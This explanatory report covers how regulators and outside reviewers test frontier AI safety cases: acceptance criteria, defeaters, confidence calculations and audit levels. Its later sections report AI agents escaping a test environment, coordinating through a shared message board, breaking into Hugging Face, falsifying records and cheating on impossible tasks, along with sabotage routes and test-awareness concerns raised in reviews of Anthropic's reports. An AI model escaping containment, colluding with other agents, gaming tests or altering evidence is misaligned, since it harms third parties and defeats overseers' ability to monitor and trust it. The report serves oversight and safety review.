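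A small doubt about the argument can also matter more than the risk estimate it produces. If there is a 1% chance that one of Alder's main assumptions is false, and the yearly risk would then be one in 1,000, that possibility alone contributes a yearly risk of one in 100,000, which is a hundred times the limit.

A company's good record helps only a little. If ten earlier models from the same company had all truly met the limit, the chance that the next one meets it would be 11 in 12, according to the formula Littlewood and Strigini use for someone with no prior opinion. Tests can show that a model is too dangerous, but they cannot rule out a rare catastrophe on their own. Most of the confidence has to come from understanding why the catastrophe would not happen, and the science behind such explanations is much weaker for AI than for nuclear reactors.

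### What developers commit to

Current criteria for frontier AI are far less precise than ONR's. The EU's Code of Practice leaves the acceptable level of risk to each developer, so any numbers have to come from the developers' own safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in other industries. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The thresholds in the frameworks often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

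These scores measure written commitments, so a company with a vague framework may be more careful in practice than its score suggests. Developers also revise their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Vague wording matters more once a law penalizes developers for breaking their frameworks. In California, penalties can reach $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

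Developers could do better without new science. A developer that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would score 54% overall, three times the median. A regulator that enforced a duty to take every practicable measure could ask each developer why it had not adopted a safeguard that a competitor already used, which would push standards up.

### Whether to set a number

A numerical limit on risk forces a developer to state how much risk it is asking the public to bear, and it lets the regulator hold every developer to the same figure. But the developer's estimate may be invented. A company that knows the limit is one in 10 million can adjust its guesses until the result is one in 11 million, and a regulator would struggle to prove that the true figure is one in 9 million.

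Safety engineers have argued for decades about whether to require a numerical probability of failure. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini describe practitioners, some of whom they respect, who think that nobody can calculate the probability of failure from design faults, and that demanding the figure wastes effort and tempts people to delude themselves. These critics would require better engineering practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between practices still depends on which would lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability. They want engineers to state both the number and how confident they are in it. They think the calculation is useful even if it shows that nobody can be confident.

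A regulator can use numerical risk estimates to set thresholds without relying on them to decide individual cases. It would first choose a tolerable yearly chance of catastrophe. It would then estimate how capable a model would have to be, and how weak its safeguards, for the risk to exceed that level, and set its thresholds well short of that point. A developer would have to meet the thresholds and also take every further measure that was reasonably practicable. Inspectors would use a numerical estimate of the total risk to spot a case where it was 100 times the limit, and would ignore a difference of 10%. Deriving the thresholds from the tolerable risk would still involve guesswork, but the regulator could do it in public and apply the result to every developer.

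The regulator could also limit how reliable a safety case may assume any one safeguard to be. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did this in the early 1990s. Operators could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had performed, so a plant that needed a lower risk also needed separate protection. If a developer cannot show that its safeguards together meet the chosen limit, the government can refuse the release or openly accept a higher risk. Littlewood and Strigini regard accepting a higher risk as a political decision, which engineers should not disguise by claiming more than their evidence can prove.

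## How a reviewer tests the argument and the evidence

Once the regulator has chosen an acceptance criterion, an official, an auditor or an outside evaluator has to check whether the safety case meets it. A sensible order is to check what the case covers, then whether its claims together support its conclusion, and then whether the evidence is sound. The reviewer then looks for reasons to doubt the case, judges how much doubt remains and decides what would require a new review. Older industries learned to review safety cases partly from ones that failed, and one of the best-known failures was the safety case for a British military aircraft.

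### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had written the aircraft's safety case with a team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ, another defence company, had served as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the government's inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave concludes that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks from a duct and from a modification for in-flight refuelling, and would have prevented the loss (executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss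 Of RAF Nimrod XV230*).

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not correct this, and Haddon-Cave held it partly responsible for the failure. In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described wider faults in military safety cases that resulted in what he called "paper safety". The cases were too long and obscure, the ministry routinely outsourced them, and the people who operated the equipment contributed too little. Some audits examined only the process.

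Regulators now warn the people who judge safety cases about these faults. ONR's guide for nuclear inspectors has one appendix on common problems and another on the shortcomings and traps that the Nimrod review identified. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for British military aircraft, has a chapter on similar pitfalls. Someone reviewing the safety case from Alder, the invented developer, could start by asking whether writing it led the company to change anything about its model. If months of analysis changed nothing, Alder may only have documented a decision it had already made.

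One disaster is not enough evidence to judge whether safety cases do more good than harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

### Checking the scope and the logic

Alder's safety case covers six months of use by customers who send requests to its servers, with the filter and monitoring switched on. The reviewer also needs to know how else Alder uses the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit can be right about the system it examined and still mislead people about the company. Alder's engineers might use a copy of Alder-2 without the filter, or a large customer might have a version with looser limits. Settings also change after testing. The reviewer should list every version in use, mark which ones the safety case covers, and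 confirm that the tested version has the same settings as the one customers receive.

To check the logic, the reviewer ignores the evidence for a while and assumes that all of Alder's claims are true. If a serious attack could still happen because of the model, the claims do not support the conclusion. Alder's original three claims fail this check in several ways:

- Claim 1 says that the model cannot carry out a complete attack by itself, and claim 2 says that it gives unskilled attackers no significant help. Neither covers a skilled criminal group that uses the model to work much faster.
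- Claim 1 concerns well-defended networks, but Alder's objective is to prevent attacks on services such as hospitals, whose networks may be poorly defended.
- Thieves could copy the model and run it without the filter or the monitoring. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft.

Alder can repair the argument by extending claim 1 to poorly defended networks and adding two claims, each of which needs its own evidence. Claim 4 is that the model, with its safeguards on, gives skilled attackers no significant help. Claim 5 is that nobody will steal the model during the six months.

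Alder is still assuming that its claims cover every serious route to harm. A method called Assurance 2.0 requires a safety case to state such an assumption as a separate "side-claim", so that a reviewer can challenge it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. The paper's checklist also covers faults in reasoning that are easy to miss in a long document. A term such as "uplift", meaning the help a model gives an attacker, may have a strict meaning in the main claim and a looser one further down. An argument may also be circular, for example if it concludes that a model lacks an ability from a test whose designers assumed that AI systems lacked it.

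### Checking and repeating the evidence

The reviewer next traces each claim to its evidence and looks for an explanation of why the evidence supports it. Feakins and colleagues found this explanation missing even in the template by Goemans and colleagues, which gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack but no argument linking the two.

For Alder's 40 failed attacks, the reviewer would ask which version of the model the testers used, what tools and how much time they gave it, and whether they discarded any runs. These details determine how much the result is worth. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe a measure of this, the logarithm of

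P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that claim 1 is true. If the claim is true, the model will almost certainly fail all 40 runs. If it is false but the testers gave the model poor tools, the model might still have an 80% chance of failing every run. The ratio of these probabilities is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, so 40 failures should raise the reviewer's confidence only from 50% to about 56%. If a skilled outside team had equipped the model so well that a capable one would have only a 5% chance of failing every run, the same 40 failures would give a ratio of 20 and raise confidence to about 95%.

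Barrett and colleagues explain that a second piece of evidence adds most when it is a different kind of evidence from the first. Another 40 runs on the same simulated network would be affected by the same flaws in that network. A test on a different network, or a trial in which human hackers work with the model, would add more.

The reviewer should then repeat some of the tests. The reviewer should choose which ones, because Alder would naturally offer those that went well. One complete attack in the repeated runs would disprove an inability claim. To test the filter, the reviewer should write new disguised requests, since Alder may have fixed the particular weaknesses its own testers found. Matching results from the repeated tests show that Alder reported them honestly, but the tests may still be poor.

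Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that developers should write safety cases at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that writing them harms developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers use a safety case to bring together evidence about risks throughout development. This is a good answer for a well-run safety case, but the Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and missed the main dangers, so a developer could put its effort into the document rather than into collecting evidence. A regulator can reduce this risk by asking for test results as they arrive and by favoring a rough document with strong evidence over a polished one with weak evidence.

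Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for mostly writing safety cases just before release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that getting through tests without crashing is only part of the argument for its safety. In their view, no other safety-critical industry would accept a developer testing a finished model, finding no problem and calling it safe. They acknowledge that some AI researchers mention earlier stages of development, but find little detail.

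The criticism matters to a regulator because a risk is often easier to remove early. The reviewer could ask when Alder first recognised the cyber risk, whether it considered removing hacking material from the training data, and what reasons it had for rejecting any safeguard. However, AI developers cannot predict a model's behaviour from such decisions as reliably as aircraft engineers can predict a wing's, so a good development record strengthens the tests but cannot replace them.

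### Looking for defeaters

Buhl and colleagues count Nancy Leveson among the engineers who warn of false assurance. She blames confirmation bias, the tendency to notice mainly the evidence that supports one's own case. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate safety arguments and spend little time making the system safe.

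The usual response is to have other people try to prove the argument wrong. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the team writing the case first attack it themselves, for example by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Experts elsewhere in the company, and then outsiders, should look for further defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system, partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. They compare the process to a trial, in which the biases of prosecution and defence largely cancel out. This works only if the challengers have enough time and access to the evidence, which a few part-time reviewers facing a large company may lack.

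There are three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false, such as a researcher's demonstration of Alder-2 completing an attack. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the quality of the evidence. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. A reviewer can record each one with the developer's answer, as in this invented log:

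| Defeater | Alder's answer | Reviewer's finding |
|---|---|---|
| The testers used an earlier version of the model. | Alder repeated the 40 runs on the final version, and the model failed again. | Refuted. The logs confirm it. |
| The simulated network had no staff watching it. | Staff would make an attack harder, so the model should also fail when they are present. | Refuted. |
| A user who gets past the filter has up to a day before the monitoring flags the account. | Few users would try. | Upheld. A day may be long enough, so Alder must respond faster or withdraw the claim. |
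| The model may have recognised the office tasks as tests. | The tasks closely resembled real work. | Unresolved. Alder has not shown that the model could not tell the difference. |

Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects, and every claim that depends on it, without support. A developer can leave a defeater unresolved only by showing that the risk from it is negligible and explicitly accepting that risk. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with the defeaters that are most likely to hold and easiest to investigate, so that any fatal flaw is found early.

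Turning the log into a score can mislead, because the score depends on how hard people looked for defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that counts how many of the known defeaters the developer has resolved. Alder would have resolved two out of four, but a reviewer who listed only the first two would give it a perfect score. One unresolved defeater can also matter more than 20 resolved ones. Standard lists of defeaters would help reviewers to be equally thorough. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes one drawn from public safety cases, though its usefulness to reviewers is still untested.

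### Writing the opposing case

Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators should also consider a "risk case", a document arguing that the system is too dangerous. An opponent who has to build a whole argument may find combinations of weaknesses that they would miss if they only listed separate doubts. For Alder, the opponent might describe a skilled group that steals a customer's account, disguises its requests and finishes within the day it takes for the monitoring to respond.

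Feakins and colleagues object that safety engineering has already considered risk cases and rejected them, as Britain's Ministry of Defence did after a review. The idea's earlier supporters wanted risk cases to replace safety cases, whereas Clymer and colleagues want both. Feakins and colleagues also find that the proposal lacks detail.

The name "risk case" has been used for two different things. Haddon-Cave recommended in the Nimrod review that the ministry rename its safety cases "risk cases", while Clymer and colleagues use the name for a second document that argues against the safety case. The rejection of Haddon-Cave's new name is therefore little reason to doubt the value of this second document. Some safety engineers already use opposing arguments. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the "counter-cases" of Assurance 2.0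 as a way to reduce confirmation bias.

The practical difficulties are more serious. The opponent needs confidential information, and somebody other than the developer should probably pay for the work. A weak risk case is also little evidence that the model is safe, because the opponent may have lacked skill or time. If the regulator simply chose the stronger document, Alder could win because its opponent did poor work, so the developer should still have to show that the model is safe.

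### How doubt accumulates

Suppose Alder resolves every defeater and the reviewer becomes 95% confident in each of its five claims. The conclusion needs all five to be true. If they are independent, so that learning that one is false would say nothing about the others, the reviewer multiplies the confidences:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

The claims are probably not independent, since the same hurried team may have tested several of them. Even without assuming independence, the reviewer can calculate a minimum confidence in all five. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 25%, and confidence that all five are true is at least 75%. It is exactly 75% only if no two claims could be false together. It could be as high as 95% if the claims would all be false in exactly the same circumstances.

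A 23% doubt about the argument does not mean a 23% chance of a catastrophe, because even if claim 5 is false and somebody steals the model, the thief may never use it for an attack. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster, which is separate from any probability in the forecast itself.

Barrett and colleagues calculated how confident a reviewer would need to be in each component of one small part of the cyber template, on how quickly a developer could respond to a new type of attack. This part had seven components, and a full safety case has many more. To be 95% confident in this part as a whole, a reviewer had to be about 99.3% confident in each component. When they tried lower figures, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims, multiplying the figures gave an overall confidence of 20%, and adding the doubts gave no assurance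 at all.

The calculation also gives more thorough arguments lower scores. Alder's original three claims would have scored 86% at 95% each. Adding the two missing claims improved the argument but lowered the score to 77%.

Bloomfield and Rushby included both calculations in Assurance 2.0. In December 2025 they stopped recommending either for general use, because both produce very low figures for any large argument and mostly leave out how its claims relate to one another. Sometimes several claims are all necessary, as Alder's are, but sometimes two different kinds of evidence support the same claim, and confidence should rise when the second arrives. Suppose either of two tests would be enough to establish a claim. If each leaves a 10% doubt and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method uses a different formula for each kind of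 relationship, but the reviewer still has to supply the starting figures, which are largely matters of judgement.

Barrett and colleagues tried to make such judgements more consistent by asking 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini to act as a panel of different experts and revise their estimates over several rounds. On 100 general forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel then estimated how likely doubts about the cyber template were to prove valid. It gave 67% to the doubt that developers have incentives not to shut down a model, and 19% to the doubt that a model might scheme to evade the tests. Repeating the exercise ten times gave similar answers, but these could still be wrong, because copies of one model may make the same mistake.

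### What to report instead of one number

Barrett and colleagues report that, of the 19 people interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 13 viewed numerical methods for assessing confidence negatively and one viewed them positively. But verbal estimates can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the Challenger disaster, however, NASA's managers relied on numerical estimates that did not capture engineers' serious doubts.

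*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends judging a safety case from four perspectives: its logic, the probability that its claims are true, how well it survives challenge, and the risks that remain. A reviewer should assign numbers only after the logic holds and the defeaters (specific reasons to doubt the argument) have been dealt with, because a calculation cannot correct for a route to harm that the argument omits.

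For Alder, the reviewer could report whether the five claims cover every known route, how strong the evidence for each claim is, which defeaters remain and who has accepted the risk from them. Numbers would mainly help in deciding where more work is worthwhile. If the reviewer were 99% confident in each of four claims but only 70% confident that nobody would steal the model, overall confidence would be about 67%, assuming independence. Perfect evidence for the other four claims would raise overall confidence only to 70%, so Alder should spend its effort on security. Barrett and colleagues also recommend diagrams to show executives where the doubts lie, since the people who decide on a release may have little technical background.

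Some researchers want frontier AI developers to have common guidelines for assessing confidence, but could find none in early 2025. Without such guidelines, one reviewer's "high confidence" may be another's "moderate confidence", and a regulator could not easily compare the two.

### How much access each conclusion requires

A reviewer's access limits how strong a conclusion they can draw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how far readers can rely on an audit. The conclusions in the table are based on their examples, adapted to Alder.

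| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months. Several versions of the model through the normal interface, with and without filters, and a few internal documents. | "In three weeks of tests, we found no evidence that Alder-2 can complete an attack." | Abilities that need more skill to reveal, and practices that differ from the documents. |
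| 2. Moderate | Months. Some access to the model's inner workings, the full safety case, samples of logs and training data, and interviews with staff. | "We repeated Alder's main tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure." | Problems in anything outside the sample, secret models and sophisticated fraud. |
| 3. High | Years. Full access to all models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring. | "We can see every major training run, and Alder has no secret ones above the agreed size." | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself. |
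| 4. Very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams. | "Alder is keeping to the agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat." | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of. |

The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whether or not it is favourable. At level 1 the auditor mostly has to believe what the company says, so the conclusion covers one system for a short time. At level 2 the auditor verifies most or all of the safety case, and at level 3 every part that matters. A level 3 audit could therefore establish, with little doubt, that Alder's safeguards are poor.

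Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was achievable, expected level 2 to be possible by mid-2026 with enough investment, and thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. A law that lets a regulator see Alder's logs and question its staff does not by itself provide reliable ways to detect a hidden training run.

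These levels are most useful to a regulator for judging whether an audit's conclusion is strong enough for the decision at hand. A level 1 audit might be enough for a minor update to a weak model. But if Alder's case depends on preventing theft and on monitoring that works every day, a few weeks of access to the model would leave most of the argument unchecked.

### Setting conditions and reopening the case

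A sound conclusion about Alder-2 can become false when the model, its safeguards or its attackers change. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. They would review slow-changing matters, such as a company's management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automated monitoring would track settings and behaviour that can change daily.

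The regulator could make its approval conditional on Alder keeping to the limits in its scope and on the monitoring responding within an agreed time. The regulator would reopen the case early if a theft succeeded, a way past the filter became widely shared or a new type of attack appeared, as it would after retraining. Alder would have to report each of these events by a fixed deadline, and the regulator would decide in advance which ones required Alder to suspend access during the review.

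New types of attack are the hardest to handle. Barrett and colleagues examine a hypothetical promise to take a model offline within seven days of one appearing. The developer has one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch off the model, which adds up to seven only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. One day may be too short for detection, because attackers try to stay hidden and some have exploited weaknesses for long periods before anyone noticed. A company may also pass a shutdown rehearsal and then hesitate in a real emergency, when switching off the model would cost it money. A regulator could reduce the risk of hesitation by naming an official who can order the shutdown.

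The doubt about detection is harder to resolve, because nobody can estimate the harm from a type of attack that nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers may need to rely more on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Much of that is outside Alder's control. For example, a hospital is safer from an unforeseen attack if it can keep treating patients when its computers fail. Alder cannot promise that the hospital can do this, so the regulator would need evidence from the hospital too.

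## What outside reviews of developers' risk reports have found

Anthropic publishes the documents that most resemble a full safety case. The company wrote the first, from October 2025, as practice for duties that its safety framework might later impose. That document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe.

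In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar report about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, summarises the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic lists eight routes by which the model could contribute to a catastrophe without a person directing it. For example, it might hide weaknesses in software to help later models, corrupt their training data, copy itself out of the company's control or distort decisions inside a government. For each route, Anthropic names the factors that make harm less likely and estimates how much each helps.

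Anthropic bases its argument on four broader claims: its training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, tests of Opus 4.6 found no sign of such goals, the model very probably could not have hidden them, and it is too limited to do ambitious harm under the company's monitoring. The argument covers Opus 4.6 and similar future models, as long as its stated assumptions remain true.

So the report has a scope, an argument and evidence, but its acceptance criterion is weak. "Very low but not negligible" is as hard to check as "very unlikely", the phrase Alder, the invented developer, used. METR also points out that Anthropic never says how much misbehaviour in tests, or what kind, would count as a sign of dangerous goals. Without that, a reader cannot tell which results would have made the model fail.

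OpenAI introduced safety cases more recently, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company says a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before release to customers. An internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may also examine these decisions. This describes a process, but a regulator would still need to see the safety argument for a particular model. Google DeepMind has published such an argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not define basic terms.

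### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team its full report, including five passages it planned to withhold from the public. The team also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and asked the company more than two dozen questions. METR sent Anthropic a first review after two weeks. Anthropic returned a revised report six days later, and METR submitted an updated review the next day.

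METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. In its first review it rated 15 claims and found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight, though none serious enough to overturn the main conclusion. It agreed with nine claims, mostly agreed with five and was uncertain about one, the claim that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. This uncertainty also affects Anthropic's arguments about three of the eight routes to harm, which relied on the same tests.

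METR doubted the tests because it expected models to recognise many of the scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the models' behaviour. METR had also seen Opus 4.6 cheat in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks. Such cheating is far less serious than sabotage, but METR took it as a hint that the tests might have missed something worse.

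The other main objection concerned the evidence about the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher within three months, given better supporting software. But METR pointed to the model's system card, which showed that three of them had first thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR did not know how Anthropic had followed up and suspected that the follow-up might have pressured them.

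Private information sometimes raised new doubts. Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undiscovered errors.

After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two of its eight significant objections and six minor ones. The two were that Anthropic had considered too few of the training stages at which dangerous goals could arise, and that it had not said clearly which abilities sabotage would require. Anthropic could fix both by rewriting. The objections about evaluation awareness remained, probably because answering them would take new experiments.

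METR (2025) had also reviewed the pilot report, which helped it notice an omission in the 2026 report. In the pilot, Anthropic said it assumed that no other major AI developer used its models at scale with weaker safeguards. Anthropic left this out of the 2026 report, although one of the report's eight arguments, on sabotage inside other AI companies, would be much weaker if the assumption were false. A reviewer new to the company could easily have missed the change.

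### A sound conclusion with weak evidence

In May, METR (2026) published a harsher review of another Anthropic document, the section on automated research in the company's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of its models, but the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research, and so add to the danger, well before automating it completely.

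METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR similarly acknowledged in the sabotage review that it would have been less confident in its verdict if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

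A regulator that has to approve a model before release would not have this evidence. Based on METR's assessment, it would have had good reason to send the section on automated research back to Anthropic, even though its conclusion later looked right. A few weeks without apparent problems after release are also much better evidence about some risks than others. If a model could automate a whole field of research, its customers would probably notice quickly, but sabotage could stay hidden for much longer.

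### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran tens of thousands of copies as agents, which are models that act through software tools. To measure the models' full abilities, it used weaker safeguards than its products have. Some agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

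OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate AI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

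Several assumptions behind the test were false. The table compares them with what happened, according to Wijk and colleagues and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and adds a question a reviewer could have asked beforehand.

| Assumption | What happened | Question for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent works alone. | Agents left messages for one another on an internal system that they shared. | What can all the agents reach? |
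| The agents cannot reach the internet. | They reached it in May, and again in July on the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the affected system. | Who has tried to break out since the last repair? |
| An agent with an impossible task will give up. | Of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, 93% came from a group that no OpenAI model had ever solved. | What does the model do when it cannot succeed honestly? |
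| The records show what the agents did. | Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records that the investigators studied. | Could the model alter the evidence? |
| Staff will notice a breakout quickly. | OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. | How quickly has the monitoring caught a realistic breakout? |

The impossible tasks point to a gap in Alder's evidence too. If its model could complete all 5,000 office tasks honestly, the test did not show what the model would do when it could succeed only by breaking into another system.

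*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) compares the OpenAI incident with cases at Anthropic and Google, where badly configured test environments reportedly gave agents a route to real systems. Google's model reportedly stopped after gaining unauthorised access, whereas Anthropic described cases in which its models failed to recognise or respect the test's limits. The paper concludes that testing a highly capable agent can itself be high-risk. A safety case that covers only customers' use of a model, as Alder's does, would not address that risk.

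### Whether a review could have found the problem

A review before release would probably not have prevented the attack, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover such a model either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company assesses risks under EU and Californian law, covers its released models but only some internal uses.

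A review of the test environment would have had a better chance. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet. But OpenAI says the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The Next Web reports that an alert in June did not stop the testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or did not act on.

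Someone who read only a safety case would probably have missed these signs, because the people who wrote it might not have known about them. A reviewer who could interview the research team and read its alerts might have found them, which is a reason to have supervisors who stay in contact with a company's staff, as Wills recommends. But the warnings are easier to recognise after the attack than they were in June, when a reviewer would have had to pick them out from other alerts and realise that agents leaving notes for one another could end up attacking another company.

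Wijk and colleagues did not try to settle this question. Under their agreement with OpenAI, they did not examine how well its safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated other systems or whether the planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not check this claim. If it is true, the greatest danger came from running the tests without those safeguards.

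By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI says it now monitors all internal use of models with tools, and that it continuously has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their test environments. A regulator could ask for the results of those attempts, including the successful ones, because they would be more informative than a description of the barriers.

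### Time, staff and access

These reviews suggest that a few skilled people can examine an important part of a developer's argument in weeks, and that access to the company matters more than time. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's public document worked part-time for three months and still could not resolve basic ambiguities. METR withdrew some of its objections to the Opus 4.6 report as soon as Anthropic answered its questions.

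The volume of data made the investigation at OpenAI harder. The three investigators spent six days on the premises, interviewed nine researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not read most of this themselves, so they analysed it with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found its analysis often unreliable and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A regulator doing similar work should use models from more than one developer and have people check a sample of the results.

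OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data, and both times they substantially expanded and revised their findings. A regulator that allowed itself only one short visit might have published the initial findings.

Outside reviewers can tell the public whether the text a developer withholds is important. METR read all five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report. It judged whether Anthropic had given the right reasons for withholding them, whether the public's interest in seeing them outweighed the harm to the company, and whether they were relevant to any of METR's disagreements. It found that publishing them would not have told the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself.

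However, this works only if an outsider can see the text. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policy of April 2026 promises public risk reports with few redactions and private versions for outside reviewers. But the company redacted key sections of its risk report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and outsiders could not reproduce its main safety results. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. If authors cannot show their evidence even to confidential reviewers, they may mention it as background but may not use it to claim that a model is safe enough to release. The rule would also suit a regulator, though one with the power to demand documents would need it less often.

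### Who sets the terms

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to these reviews voluntarily and had considerable control over them. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, although the only change it required was to the wording of one minor point. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, agreed on their seven questions and could remove any non-public information from their findings. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI and reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said otherwise.

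Both companies seem to have used these powers sparingly. But a veto could keep a damning review from the public, so the published reviews may be more favourable than the full set of reviews. Anthropic's openness is also not evidence about developers that have not admitted outside reviewers. Brundage and colleagues say that current practice reaches, at best, the lowest of their four levels of assurance, and they warn that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments.

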